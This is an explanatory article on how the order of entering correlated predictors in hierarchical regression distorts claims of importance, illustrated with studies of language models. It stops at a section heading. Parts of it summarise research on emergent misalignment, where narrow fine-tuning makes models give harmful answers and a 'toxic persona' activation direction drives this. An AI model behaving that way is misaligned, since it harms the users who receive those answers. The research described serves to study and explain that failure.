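# How the order of entering predictors distorts claims about what explains AI model behaviour

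## Variance explained and correlated predictors

Regression is a statistical method for predicting an outcome from one or more predictors. Researchers who study AI models use it to investigate what explains a model's behaviour, for instance why one language model gives harmful answers more often than another. A regression accounts for some share of the variation in the outcome, and people naturally want to divide that share among the predictors. A common way is to add the predictors one at a time and credit each with the resulting increase in the share explained. If the predictors are correlated, the credit each receives depends on the order in which the analyst added them.

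Suppose two analysts have the same data on several hundred language models, each of which a lab has fine-tuned (trained further) on a specialised dataset. They want to explain how much each model's rate of harmful answers rose, using two predictors: how far the model's internal activity moved in a direction associated with a malicious character, and how closely its training data resembled harmful text. The first analyst starts with the internal shift, which accounts for 36% of the variation, then adds the data measure, which accounts for another 3%, and concludes that the internal shift is what matters. The second starts with the data measure, which accounts for 30%, then adds the internal shift, which accounts for another 9%, and concludes that the data are what matters. Both finish with the same regression, the same predictions and the same total of 39%, and neither has made an arithmetic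 error.

Those models are fictional, but the dispute has a real precedent in the Coleman Report of 1966. The report, a survey of about 600,000 American pupils ordered by Congress, concluded that schools have little influence on achievement independent of a child's background. Coleman's team had entered family background first and school characteristics second. Writing in Education Next fifty years later, the economist Eric Hanushek points out that this procedure attributes to family background all the variation in achievement that it shares with schools. If children of better-educated parents attend schools with more experienced teachers, the first step already includes some of the teachers' effect. In the second step, only the part of teacher experience that is uncorrelated with family background can explain any further variation.

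### R² and ΔR²

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Zero means there is no linear relation.

R² extends the idea to any number of predictors. Start by guessing the average outcome for every case, square each error, and add up the squares; the result is the total sum of squares. Then let the regression do the guessing and add up the squared errors that remain. R² is the proportion by which the sum has fallen:

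$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{SS_{\text{residual}}}{SS_{\text{total}}} = \frac{SS_{\text{explained}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

University of Virginia Library's *Hierarchical Linear Regression* works this through on simulated data about the happiness of 100 people. The total sum of squares is 240.84. A regression on age and gender leaves 233.97 of it, adding the number of friends leaves 209.27, and adding the number of pets leaves 193.42. So R² climbs from .029 to .131 to .197. The rise at each step is the incremental R², or ΔR², and for pets it is .066. For a predictor X joining a set of predictors S,

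$$\Delta R^2(X \mid S) = R^2(S \cup \{X\}) - R^2(S).$$

The S in that formula is easy to forget. There is no such thing as "the ΔR² of pets", only the ΔR² of pets given age, gender and friends. (R² also never falls when a predictor joins, even a useless one, which is why the library recommends a significance test at each step.)

In hierarchical regression, researchers enter predictors in a chosen order and record the change in R² (ΔR²) at each step. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) uses this method to analyse the distances between a language model's internal representations of different numbers. The first step predicts those distances from the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The second adds an indicator for whether the pair straddles a boundary where the number of digits changes, and ΔR² measures how much variance this indicator explains beyond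 numerical distance.

Hierarchical regression is easily confused with a "hierarchical linear model", which usually means a multilevel model. Hierarchical regression enters predictors in sequence, and an analyst can use it with or without grouped data. A multilevel model handles data that come in groups, such as many answers from each of several AI models, by letting each group have its own baseline. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used a mixed-effects regression, another name for a multilevel model, to relate the design features of 77 language models to how closely their judgements of similarity between concepts match people's. It entered the features together in a single model, not in sequence.

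A predictor's first-in R² is its R² when used alone, which equals its squared correlation with the outcome. Its last-in R² is its ΔR² when it is entered after all the others. Statisticians have long used both measures; Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces the last-in version to a 1968 review, under the name "usefulness". First-in and last-in R² are equal when no predictor correlates with any other, so there is one answer to which predictor explains more, but they can differ a great deal when predictors are correlated.

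Last-in R² is also called the unique contribution, but writers use that term loosely. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) applies it to the ΔR² of every predictor in a sequence, although only the last predictor's ΔR² is calculated with all the others already in the model. Writers use "importance" even more loosely. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012) argue in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression* that the word means nothing until the researcher names the specific measure behind it. That seems right, because first-in and last-in R² are both correct but measure different things.

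### What researchers put into these regressions

Many recent examples concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers typically measure this outcome as a rate. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems and counted the share of misaligned answers it gave to questions on other subjects, which rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. Others use an average score. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had other language models grade the answers to each test question and then tried to predict the grades.

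Some candidate predictors come from inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A persona direction (or persona vector) is a direction in that space associated with a trait such as dishonesty. Projecting activations onto it measures how strongly the trait is present. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found one such direction, a feature they labelled a "toxic persona". An increase in this feature after fine-tuning distinguished their misaligned models from their aligned ones.

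Other predictors describe the training data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) compares its own method with one that ranks every other training example by its average similarity to 100 harmful examples. Others describe the training itself. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly rose as the loss, the model's remaining error on its training data, fell. They also predicted the grades from activations recorded before any fine-tuning, with an R² of 20–50% on test questions not used in the fitting.

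Model size is probably the oldest candidate predictor. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of size alone predicts scores on factual knowledge stored in the model with an R² of .81, but linguistic competence with an R² of only about .50.

### An invented example

The table that the two analysts shared can be filled out with a third predictor. It remains an invention, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Across many fine-tuned models:

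- Y, the outcome, is the change in the rate of harmful answers from before fine-tuning to after it.
- A is the activation shift along a persona direction.
- B is the similarity of the training data to harmful text.
- C is the amount of training.

The correlations are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | .60 | .55 | .40 |
| A | | .70 | .20 |
| B | | | .50 |

Six correlations are enough to calculate the R² of any combination of the three predictors without the underlying data. For now, we assume these correlations have no sampling error.

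Squaring the top row gives first-in R²s of .36 for A, about .30 for B and .16 for C. They add up to .82, yet the three predictors together explain only .44 of the variation in Y. As Nathans and colleagues explain, this generally happens with correlated predictors because the sum counts the same variation more than once. Shared variance is explained variation that two or more predictors can each account for. Most of the shared variance here involves B, which correlates strongly with A and fairly strongly with C.

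### Why the predictors overlap

A correlation of .70 between A and B may look rigged. It is modest by the standards of the field.

Predictors of model behaviour often share a cause. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made their training answers more wrong, the fine-tuned models' activations moved further along the directions for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. The training data also scored higher on those traits when projected onto the same directions using the model before fine-tuning. So a measurement inside the fine-tuned model (like A) and a measurement of the data (like B) rose together, because both depended on how wrong the answers were.

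Sometimes predictors overlap because of how they are defined. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict, before training, which kinds of misbehaviour a dataset would produce. One of their scores rates how coherently the data push towards a particular misbehaviour, and another is the highest such rating across all the misbehaviours. The two scores correlate at .97, as expected when one is the maximum of a list that includes the other. Similarly, a model with wider layers has more parameters, other things being equal, so width and parameter count will tend to correlate in any collection of models.

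Some of the correlation comes from the choices people make. If the lab in the invented example tended to train for longer on its more harmful datasets, B and C would correlate for that reason alone. Grömping remarks that correlated predictors are natural in observational data. An experimenter could break the link between B and C by assigning training lengths to datasets at random. A, the activation shift, is harder to deal with because nobody assigns it. It results from the training and will still correlate with whatever about the training produced it.

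### Prediction is not cause

R² measures how well one set of numbers predicts another. A thermometer reading predicts whether a patient feels ill, but cooling the thermometer doesn't make the patient better. Similarly, the activation shift could be a sign of misalignment without helping to cause it, and its R² would be the same.

Testing whether a direction in a model's activations causes a behaviour requires an intervention. Wang and colleagues used steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it give misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. Unlike any R², these results are evidence that the direction plays a causal role.

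Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, by contrast, taught a model the same false facts with two kinds of data. One dataset came from instructions to assert the fact and never admit it was false, and the other came from a coherent story in which the fact was true. Fine-tuning on the first produced more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, but the two datasets scored about the same on the persona directions. Those scores had risen with misalignment when the wrongness of the answers varied, so they seem to have been tracking falsehood, which was the same in both datasets.

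Even when a predictor is a cause, its share of the variance is a poor measure of what changing it would do. The economists Cain and Watts made this case in 1968 in *Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report*, using a made-up population. In their example, one extra unit of school quality always raises a child's achievement by one unit, and one extra unit of home background raises it by two. If school quality and background are uncorrelated, school quality explains a sixth of the variance. If better schools tend to be in better-off neighbourhoods, so that the correlation is .50, school quality explains half of the variance when entered first and about 9% when entered last, although its effect on achievement is the same. They also give the example of body weight. Height probably explains more of it than sugar consumption does, but someone planning a diet can change only their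 sugar consumption.

A causal theory can still be a reason to prefer one order of entry, but the theory has to come from outside the regression. Grömping shows that quite different causal arrangements lead to the same regression equation.

### Yes/no outcomes

Some outcomes are yes or no. Chen and colleagues, for example, ask whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset significantly increases a given misbehaviour. For such outcomes, researchers generally use logistic regression, which predicts a probability, and replace ordinary R² with measures that use the log-likelihood. To compute the log-likelihood, they take the logarithm of the probability that the regression assigned to what actually happened in each case, then add up these logarithms. The sum is zero for perfect predictions and negative otherwise.

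A gain in log-likelihood can play the part of ΔR². It also works for outcomes that are quantities: *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) measures how much a language model's surprise at each word helps to predict human reading times by the gain in log-likelihood on data held back from the fitting. But the raw figure is hard to interpret, since it has no natural zero for a regression without predictors. A pseudo-R² rescales it. There are several, and Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, note that none has general acceptance. The most prominent for yes/no outcomes is McFadden's index,

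$$R^2_{\text{McF}} = 1 - \frac{\ell(\text{model})}{\ell(\text{no predictors})},$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood. Chen and colleagues fitted their regression to 2,336 cases, of which 574 were a yes. Giving every case the same probability, 574 in 2,336, yields a log-likelihood of about −1,303. Their four predictors reach a McFadden index of .26, so they must have brought it to roughly −960.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe the .26 as the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that the predictors remove, which is not the same as 26% of the variance. For yes/no outcomes, the index runs from 0 to 1, as R² does. For counts, the maximum can be below 1. In their example of visits to the doctor, a perfect model would score only .71, and they recommend a related index that keeps the maximum at 1. An analyst can read the rise in any of these indices at each step, and as with ΔR², the rise depends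 on the order of entry when predictors are correlated.

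## How entry order decides which predictor wins

Everything the two analysts reported in their dispute follows from three correlations: A with the outcome, B with the outcome, and A with B. These correlations also show whether swapping the order can change which predictor wins.

### Two predictors

Put every variable on a common scale, with mean 0 and variance 1. The regression then predicts Y as β_A·A + β_B·B, where each β is a standardised coefficient: the predicted change in Y, in standard deviations, when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays put. Least squares chooses the coefficients so that the errors correlate with neither predictor, which requires

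$$r_{YA} = \beta_A + \beta_B\, r_{AB}, \qquad r_{YB} = \beta_B + \beta_A\, r_{AB}.$$

Solving the pair gives

$$\beta_A = \frac{r_{YA} - r_{YB}\, r_{AB}}{1 - r_{AB}^2}, \qquad \beta_B = \frac{r_{YB} - r_{YA}\, r_{AB}}{1 - r_{AB}^2}.$$

The top of each fraction is the predictor's own correlation with the outcome, less what it would have through the other predictor alone. The *Regression Primer*, an introduction for students of structural equation modelling, also gives R² in terms of these coefficients: multiply each one by its predictor's correlation with the outcome, then add. Substituting the two fractions into that sum produces

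$$R^2(AB) = \frac{r_{YA}^2 + r_{YB}^2 - 2\, r_{YA}\, r_{YB}\, r_{AB}}{1 - r_{AB}^2} = \frac{.3600 + .3025 - .4620}{.51} = .393.$$

This reproduces the two analysts' figures to one more decimal place. Entering A first gives .360 for A and .033 for B, while entering B first gives .303 for B and .091 for A.

Grömping writes the explained variance as three terms: β_A², β_B², and a joint term 2β_Aβ_B·r_AB that exists only because the predictors correlate. Here they are .178, .065 and .150. Going first helps because the first predictor's increment includes its own term, the whole joint term, and a fraction r_AB² of the other predictor's own term. With A first, that makes .178 + .150 + 49% of .065, or .360. B gets the remaining 51% of .065.

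Both predictors lose the same amount by going second. A's loss is its R² when used alone minus its ΔR² after B:

$$R^2(A) - [R^2(AB) - R^2(B)] = R^2(A) + R^2(B) - R^2(AB).$$

Swapping A and B doesn't change the right-hand side, so B must lose the same amount as A, which is .269 in the example. The loss is more serious for B, which loses 89% of its first-in R², than for A, which loses 75%.

The same thing happens in real data. *Hierarchical Regression Example* (Newsom, 2024) uses a textbook dataset of 15 academics to predict salary from number of publications and years since the PhD, entering the two predictors in both orders. With publications first, the increments are .346 for publications and .185 for years. With years first, they are .505 for years and .026 for publications. Each predictor's increment is .320 smaller when it is entered second, and in both orders the predictor entered first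 has the larger increment.

### When swapping the order changes the winner

J is the joint R² of A and B. If A enters first, A's increment is R²(A) and B's is J − R²(A), so A's increment is larger exactly when R²(A) is more than half of J. Likewise, if B enters first, B's increment is larger exactly when R²(B) is more than half of J.

So if each predictor alone explains more than half of what the two explain together, whichever goes first wins, and the analyst can produce either result. If only one of them passes the halfway mark, that one wins in both orders. Half of .393 is about .197, and A and B, at .360 and .303, both clear it easily. (Newsom's predictors do too, since half of .530 is .265.)

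If each predictor alone explains less than half the joint R², whichever enters *second* wins. This can't happen with ordinary overlap, where the predictors' separate R² values add up to more than the joint R². It can happen with suppression, in which a predictor contributes more once another is in the regression. Suppose A and B kept their positive correlations with the outcome but had a correlation of −.20 with each other. Their joint R² would be .828. A would explain .360 if entered first and .525 if entered second, while B would explain .303 if entered first and .468 if entered second. The winner therefore depends on the order exactly when both predictors' separate R² values are on the same side of half the joint R².

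The test needs only three R²s, so a reader can apply it by hand to any paper that reports the first-in R² for each predictor and the R² of the regression containing both.

With A and B's correlations with the outcome held at .60 and .55, the winner starts to depend on entry order once the correlation between A and B reaches only about .10. How evenly matched the two predictors are matters more. J can never be smaller than the R² of the better predictor, so with ordinary overlap, a predictor that explains less than half as much as its rival on its own can't win in either order. C's R² on its own is .160 and A's is .360, so in a regression with just those two, A has the larger increment whichever is entered first.

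### Adding a third predictor

For more than two predictors, the formula needs matrices. *Multiple Linear Regression and Correlation* (2021) gives the general version, which in this example's notation is

$$R^2 = \mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{R}^{-1}\,\mathbf{r},$$

where **r** lists the predictors' correlations with the outcome and **R** is the table of their correlations with one another. With all three predictors, the standardised coefficients come out at .50 for A, .07 for B and .27 for C. Multiplying each by its predictor's correlation with the outcome and adding gives .300 + .037 + .107, or .443 before rounding the parts. Repeating the calculation for every combination produces the all-subsets table:

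| Predictors in the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| A | .360 |
| B | .3025 |
| C | .160 |
| A, B | .393 |
| A, C | .442 |
| B, C | .323 |
| A, B, C | .443 |

Each increment is the difference between two rows (or between a row and zero, for the first predictor in). Three predictors can enter in six orders:

| Order of entry | ΔR² of A | ΔR² of B | ΔR² of C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | .360 | .033 | .050 | A |
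| A, C, B | .360 | .002 | .082 | A |
| B, A, C | .091 | .303 | .050 | B |
| B, C, A | .120 | .303 | .021 | B |
| C, A, B | .282 | .002 | .160 | A |
| C, B, A | .120 | .163 | .160 | B |

A has the largest increment in three orders and B has the largest in the other three. Oddly, B has the smallest increment in the orders where A has the largest, and it adds only .002 when it enters last. Using the same seven R²s, one analyst could report that the training data explain more than any other predictor, and another that they explain almost nothing.

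Whether B or C has the larger increment depends on when A enters the regression. If both enter before A, B's increment is larger in either order, though only by .163 to .160 when C goes first. If both enter after A, C's is larger in either order. If A enters between them, whichever went first has the larger increment. B alone explains nearly twice as much as C, but B correlates with A at .70 and C at only .20, so B has much less to add once A is in the regression.

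Adding the third predictor also makes the two-predictor test fail. When A and C are the only predictors, A has the larger increment in either order, as the test implies. But in the order C, B, A, C's increment is .160 and A's is .120, because B has already accounted for most of what A could explain. So checking pairs is not enough when other predictors enter before or between them.

Every row of the table of orders adds up to .443, apart from rounding, and this is probably part of the appeal of hierarchical regression. Wallard (2015), in *Using Explained Variance Allocation to analyse Importance of Predictors*, notes that last-in values don't generally add up to R² any more than first-in values do. In the example, the last-in values come to only .17. A single order avoids that awkwardness and looks like a proper division of the total. But there are six such divisions here, 24 with four predictors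 and more than 3.6 million with ten. (Averaging over all of them, rather than choosing one, is the idea behind the Shapley share.)

Letting software choose the order doesn't solve the problem. In forward selection, a kind of stepwise regression, the program adds the predictor with the smallest p-value at each step. Here it would add A first and then C, after which B would add only .002. Unless the sample were very large, the program would leave B out, and the analyst might never learn that B alone explains 30% of the variation. Grömping calls the allocations from such automatic procedures "quite arbitrary". In hierarchical regression the researcher chooses the order, and so has to think about it, but Ray‐Mukherjee, Nimon and colleagues (2014) point out in *Using commonality analysis in multiple regressions* that this method doesn't deal with correlated predictors either.

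### When order makes no difference

If A and B are uncorrelated, r_AB is zero and the formula for the joint R² reduces to r_YA² + r_YB². B then adds r_YB² whether or not A is already in the regression. The same holds for any number of predictors that don't correlate with each other. **R** then has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the R² of any combination is the sum of the predictors' squared correlations with the outcome. Each predictor adds its own squared correlation to that sum, whenever it is entered.

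A predictor that correlates with none of the others adds the same increment in every position, even if the others correlate strongly among themselves. *Chapter 15 Hypothesis Testing on Parts of Models*, from an introductory statistics textbook, demonstrates this with Francis Galton's data on 898 people. It predicts each person's height from their sex, their father's height, their mother's height and the number of children in their family. Family size accounts for 185.5 units of the sum of squares when it enters first and 12.0 when it enters last. The chapter then splits family size into two parts, one that the other three predictors can reproduce exactly and one that is uncorrelated with all of them. The uncorrelated part accounts for 12.0 units whether it enters first or last.

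The table below shows cases where A and B are correlated with each other. Only that correlation varies, and each predictor's correlation with the outcome is the same as before.

| r_AB | Joint R² | ΔR² of A, entered second | ΔR² of B, entered second | Loss from going second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .663 | .360 | .303 | 0 |
| .20 | .553 | .250 | .193 | .110 |
| .50 | .443 | .141 | .083 | .219 |
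| .70 | .393 | .091 | .033 | .269 |
| .90 | .361 | .058 | .001 | .302 |

B's increment shrinks quickly at first as the correlation rises. A correlation of .20, which many researchers would ignore, already reduces it by more than a third.

A higher correlation between two predictors increases the loss over most of the range, but not near the top. *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022) uses simulations to explore what happens as that correlation varies, building on a 2005 analysis by Friedman and Wall. The loss peaks when the correlation between the predictors equals the weaker predictor's correlation with the outcome divided by the stronger's. For B and A, this is .55/.60, or about .92. At that point B adds nothing after A, so the loss equals B's entire first-in R². Above it, B's coefficient turns negative, B adds something again, and the loss shrinks. The turning point is lower when one predictor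 is much weaker than the other, and for A and C it would be .67.

Galton's data show that overlap alone is not enough to judge how much entry order matters. The other three predictors explain only 3% of the variation in family size, yet family size's increment falls by more than nine-tenths when it is entered last. Family size explains under 2% of the variation in height on its own, and a slight overlap with sex, which explains about half, is enough to account for most of that.

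### Why a significant step doesn't rank the predictors

Researchers usually test the significance of ΔR² at each step. The test assesses whether an increase as large as the observed one would be surprising if the new predictor added nothing to those already in the regression. A significant ΔR² at a late step therefore doesn't show that the new predictor outperforms the earlier ones.

Suppose the two analysts have 400 models. Adding the internal shift after the training data gives an F-statistic of about 22, and adding them in the reverse order gives about 59. The F-statistic is the usual test statistic for ΔR², and larger values are stronger evidence that ΔR² is not zero. Both p-values are far below .001, so each analyst can truthfully report that the predictor they added second explains significant variance beyond the first, but neither claim establishes which predictor explains more.

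A non-significant step doesn't prove that a predictor is unrelated to the outcome. In Galton's data, the p-value for family size is .0000000004 when it enters first and .107 when it enters last. *Chapter 15 Hypothesis Testing on Parts of Models* says that both p-values are right because they test different null hypotheses. The first tests whether family size explains nothing by itself, and the second tests whether it explains nothing beyond sex and the parents' heights.

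Sample size complicates matters further. Cain and Watts write out the relation between a predictor's last-in R² and its F-statistic:

$$F = \frac{\Delta R^2\,(n - k - 1)}{1 - R^2},$$

where *n* is the number of cases, *k* is the number of predictors and R² belongs to the full regression. For a given ΔR², F grows almost in proportion to *n*. B's last-in increment of .002 would be nowhere near significant with 400 models (F is about 1.2), but with 2,000 it would have a p-value of about .015. B would be no more important in the larger study. Cain and Watts suspected that a confusion between statistical and substantive significance was how the Coleman Report came to use variance explained as its measure of strength in the first place.

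In the draft open textbook *Advanced Statistics*, McKee repeats the methodologist Elazar Pedhazur's point that incremental R² is fine for examining one variable while controlling for others, but is not a valid way to determine their relative importance. I agree. The test at a given step directly tests whether A adds something that B does not, but saying that A matters more than B means comparing two increments that the analyst measured against different starting points.

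### Why the final coefficients don't move

The increments change with the order of entry, but the coefficients of the final regression do not. In all six orders, the final standardised coefficients are .50 for A, .07 for B and .27 for C. These coefficients depend only on the correlations among all the variables, which are the same whichever predictor enters first. An increment is the difference in fit between the regressions just before and just after a predictor is added, so it depends on which predictors are already in.

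In Newsom's output, the final regression is the same for both orders of entry. It predicts a salary 122 higher for each additional publication and 983 higher for each additional year since the PhD, with the same standard errors and p-values. Only the earlier steps differ. The coefficient for publications is 336 before years since the PhD is added.

Reading the coefficients instead of the increments therefore removes the order artifact but not the underlying ambiguity. *Chapter 15 Hypothesis Testing on Parts of Models* warns against treating the coefficients as more objective just because they don't change when the terms are rearranged. Each coefficient describes a predictor's relation to the outcome with the others held fixed, which is the wrong comparison if one predictor works through another. If harmful training data cause misbehaviour by shifting the model's internal activity, holding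 that activity fixed removes the route by which the data act. The coefficients also depend on which predictors the analyst included. With only A and B in the regression, B's coefficient is .25; adding C reduces it to .07.

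## Finding order effects in published studies of AI models

Newsom printed the salary regression in both orders, which made the reversal easy to see. Most papers print only one order, so the reader has to work out whether another would have changed the conclusion. In most cases, this takes four steps.

1. Find the order. Look for numbered steps in the methods section, or for a table in which each row adds a group of predictors to the row above. Sometimes only the analysis code shows it.
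2. Find the reason for it. The researchers may have a theory about what causes what, or may want to control for something dull before testing something interesting. Some give no reason.
3. Read the exact wording of the conclusion. "B adds to A" is a claim about the ΔR² of B given A, and no other order can contradict it. "A matters more than B" and "A is the main driver" are comparisons, and comparisons can be order artifacts. "Unique" should refer to a last-in R².
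4. Recompute the reverse order if the published numbers allow it.

A list of increments doesn't go far in the fourth step. With three predictors, it yields only three of the seven R²s in the all-subsets table. The final table of coefficients is more useful than it looks. Rearranging Cain and Watts's formula turns each coefficient's t-statistic into that predictor's last-in R², because F equals t² when the test concerns a single coefficient:

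$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{t^2\,(1 - R^2)}{n - k - 1}.$$

If the two analysts had 400 models, A's coefficient in the full regression would have a t-statistic of 9.24, which gives a last-in R² of .120. Subtracting that from .443 leaves .323, the R² of B and C together. So if a paper with three predictors prints their correlations with the outcome, the final t-statistics, the total R² and the number of cases, a reader can rebuild the whole all-subsets table. (This works for ordinary linear regression, but not for the logistic and mixed-effects regressions below.)

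### Three markers of artificial agents

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Yin Jun Phua trained small neural networks to act in a grid world. Some had a "workspace", a shared memory that broadcasts information to the rest of the network. Some of those also had a "self-model", which monitored the workspace and estimated whether the agent's next decision would be correct. Phua then tried to predict how much each agent's accuracy fell in conditions unlike its training, using three markers inspired by theories of consciousness:

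- The broadcast index measures how widely the slots of the workspace share information.
- The complexity marker compares the network's response to a pulse of noise on correct and incorrect trials.
- The metacognition marker measures how well the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A score of .50 is chance.

Phua entered the markers in that order. The broadcast index explained about 15% of the variation, the complexity marker added about 2%, and the metacognition marker added about 19%, for a total of about 37% (the increments don't sum exactly because of rounding). Phua labels the steps as layers and finds the pattern consistent with a hierarchy in which the first two markers provide the foundation. Any order of entry would produce layers, so the regression is not evidence for one hierarchy over another. Phua also calls each increment a unique contribution,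 which is true only of the final 19%.

The order of entry can't be fully reversed from the published figures, because the text gives a single-predictor R² only for the broadcast index and the paper reports no correlations among the markers. The complexity marker can't explain more alone than it does together with the broadcast index, so its R² when entered first lies somewhere between 0 and 17%. If it is above 8.5%, half of what the pair explains, then whichever of the two is entered first has the larger increment. If it is below 8.5%, the broadcast index has the larger increment in both orders. The paper doesn't report enough to tell which is the case, so it would be wrong to conclude either that the 2% is an order artifact or that the complexity marker is nearly useless.

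The metacognition marker's lead is less likely to depend on the order of entry. If there is no suppression, a marker's increment can only shrink as other markers enter before it. The broadcast index would then add at most 15%, the complexity marker at most 17%, and the metacognition marker at least 19%, so the metacognition marker would have the largest increment in all six orders.

Phua makes little of that lead for a different reason. The metacognition score is close to .50 for every agent without a self-model, so it is almost a yes/no label for whether an agent was designed with one. Phua therefore cautions against treating its contribution as independent evidence and relies on the other two markers for comparisons across designs. The broadcast index has a milder version of the same problem, since Phua sets it to zero for agents without a workspace. The broadcast and metacognition scores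 also probably overlap by construction, because the self-model agents are workspace agents with an extra part.

Phua reports that adding the metacognition marker raises the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes to about .79 on the data used for fitting, which implies an R² of .62 rather than the reported .37. When Phua predicted each case from a regression fitted to the others, the correlation was about .62, which squares to .38. The 37% may therefore come from these held-out predictions, but the paper doesn't say so. If the total were .62, the last step would explain about 45% of the variance.

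### A claim that names its baseline

Jon-Paul Cacioli's *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* is a much easier case. Before collecting data, Cacioli registered the prediction that crossing a digit-count boundary would explain variance beyond log-distance. This fixes the order, because log-distance must be entered first. The prediction held at every layer in the main analysis of all six models. The average ΔR² ranged from .050 in one version of Llama 3 to .267 in Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model.

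Cacioli also chose the stricter order for testing the boundary. He entered log-distance first, which gave it all the shared variance, and tested the boundary on what was left. Both predictors depend only on the numbers shown to the models, so a reader can calculate their correlation without running a model. Across the 136 pairs of whole numbers from 4 to 20, the predictors correlate at .71, almost exactly the correlation between A and B in the invented example. Pairs that straddle 10 have an average log-distance of .85, against .30 for the other pairs.

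A last-in R² can still mislead if the first predictor has the wrong form. If a model's internal distances rose with numerical distance but not logarithmically, a boundary indicator might pick up part of the misfit. Cacioli tested for this with a false boundary at 15. In all six models, adding a boundary effect to a log-distance template improved its match to the internal distances at 10 but worsened it at 15.

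Cacioli goes further in one sentence, calling the boundary effect "proportionally dominant" in Phi. If this means that the boundary has a larger ΔR² in Phi than in the other models, the comparison is fair, because the predictors were entered in the same order for every model. If it means that the boundary explains more than log-distance does, the claim depends on the order of entry, and the published numbers are just enough to show that dependence.

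The boundary's ΔR² after log-distance equals β²(1 − .71²), where β is the boundary's standardised coefficient, so a ΔR² of .267 implies a β² of about .53. If log-distance also has a positive coefficient, the boundary alone must explain at least .53 of the variance, so it explains much more than log-distance if it is entered first. Log-distance alone must explain at least .71² × .53, or about .265, and more if its own coefficient is appreciable. If log-distance is entered first, it therefore explains at least about as much as the boundary's .267. This does not affect the registered prediction, which did not rank the two predictors.

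### Designs that keep predictors apart

Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, published enough to compute the results for both orders of entry. They took 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, scrambled each in all 23 possible ways, and asked twelve language models to restore the original. To test whether the models simply remember common expressions, the researchers used logistic regression to predict success from the expression's frequency and its structure: how many neighbouring characters the scramble left together, how far the characters moved, and the expression's grammatical type.

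McFadden's pseudo-R² was .052 for frequency alone, .109 for structure alone and .162 for both. The researchers also report AUC, the probability that a regression ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give an AUC of .50. The AUC was .615 for frequency, .688 for structure and .735 for both. The table shows the increments calculated from these figures.

| Measure and order | Frequency | Structure |
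|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-R², frequency first | .052 | .110 |
| Pseudo-R², structure first | .053 | .109 |
| AUC above .50, frequency first | .115 | .120 |
| AUC above .50, structure first | .047 | .188 |

By pseudo-R², order makes practically no difference, because every expression appears in all 23 scrambles, so common and rare expressions have exactly the same mix of displaced and undisturbed characters. Only grammatical type could correlate with frequency. Kang and colleagues conclude that structure adds explanatory power beyond familiarity. They could also have concluded that structure explains more than familiarity, since it has the larger increment in both orders.

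The AUC rows look quite different, although they come from the same predictors. Frequency's gain falls by more than half when it is entered second. AUC can't exceed 1 and each further gain is harder to achieve, so even the separate gains from two unrelated predictors don't generally add up to their combined gain. The drop therefore isn't a sign of overlap. More generally, a small gain in AUC or accuracy at a late step doesn't necessarily mean that the predictors share variance.

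The researchers' full regression also includes the script and the identity of the language model, which together raise the pseudo-R² from .162 to .281. This increase of .119 is larger than the increase from adding structure. The researchers don't report a pseudo-R² for script and model alone, so readers can't calculate how much the two would contribute if entered first, but the researchers don't rank this increase against the others.

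A similar design protects Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, who asked seven language models to record 115 features of rituals, such as dancing or fasting, from 567 anthropological texts. They scored each ritual by F1, which combines how many of the features a model marked as present really were present with how many of the present features it found. They then added predictors in three groups:

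- Model factors (which language model and which style of prompt) explained 36.5% of the variation in scores.
- Text factors, such as length, readability and region, raised this to 38.6%.
- Task factors, such as whether a feature had two options or several, added another 0.9 points.

The text factors entered second and added only two points, but they would probably explain about 2% wherever they entered. The seven language models worked through the same set of rituals, so the text factors can hardly correlate with the model factors. A small gain from factors entered second is still a reason to suspect an order effect, and Goodall and colleagues don't report the regression on text factors alone that would confirm the 2% estimate.

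Their texts do overlap with another part of the mixed-effects regression, the separate baseline for each ritual. With those baselines included, the regression explains about 71% of the variance before the text factors enter and 72% after. Each ritual has only one text, so its baseline can account for the effect of anything about that text. The 2% covers only the measured text factors, when they take precedence over the baselines, so texts could matter far more through qualities nobody measured. The researchers make the same point when they attribute much of the explainable variance to differences between rituals.

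The ranking of the three groups changes with the choice of outcome. In single answers about features that were really present, model and text factors together explained 3.8% of the variation in whether the answer was right. Adding task factors raised this to 22.5%, the largest increment even though they entered last. For features that were really absent, model factors again explained the most, at 24.9%. Task factors could explain little in the analysis of whole rituals, because every ritual's score covers nearly the same list of features.

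### Rivals in separate regressions

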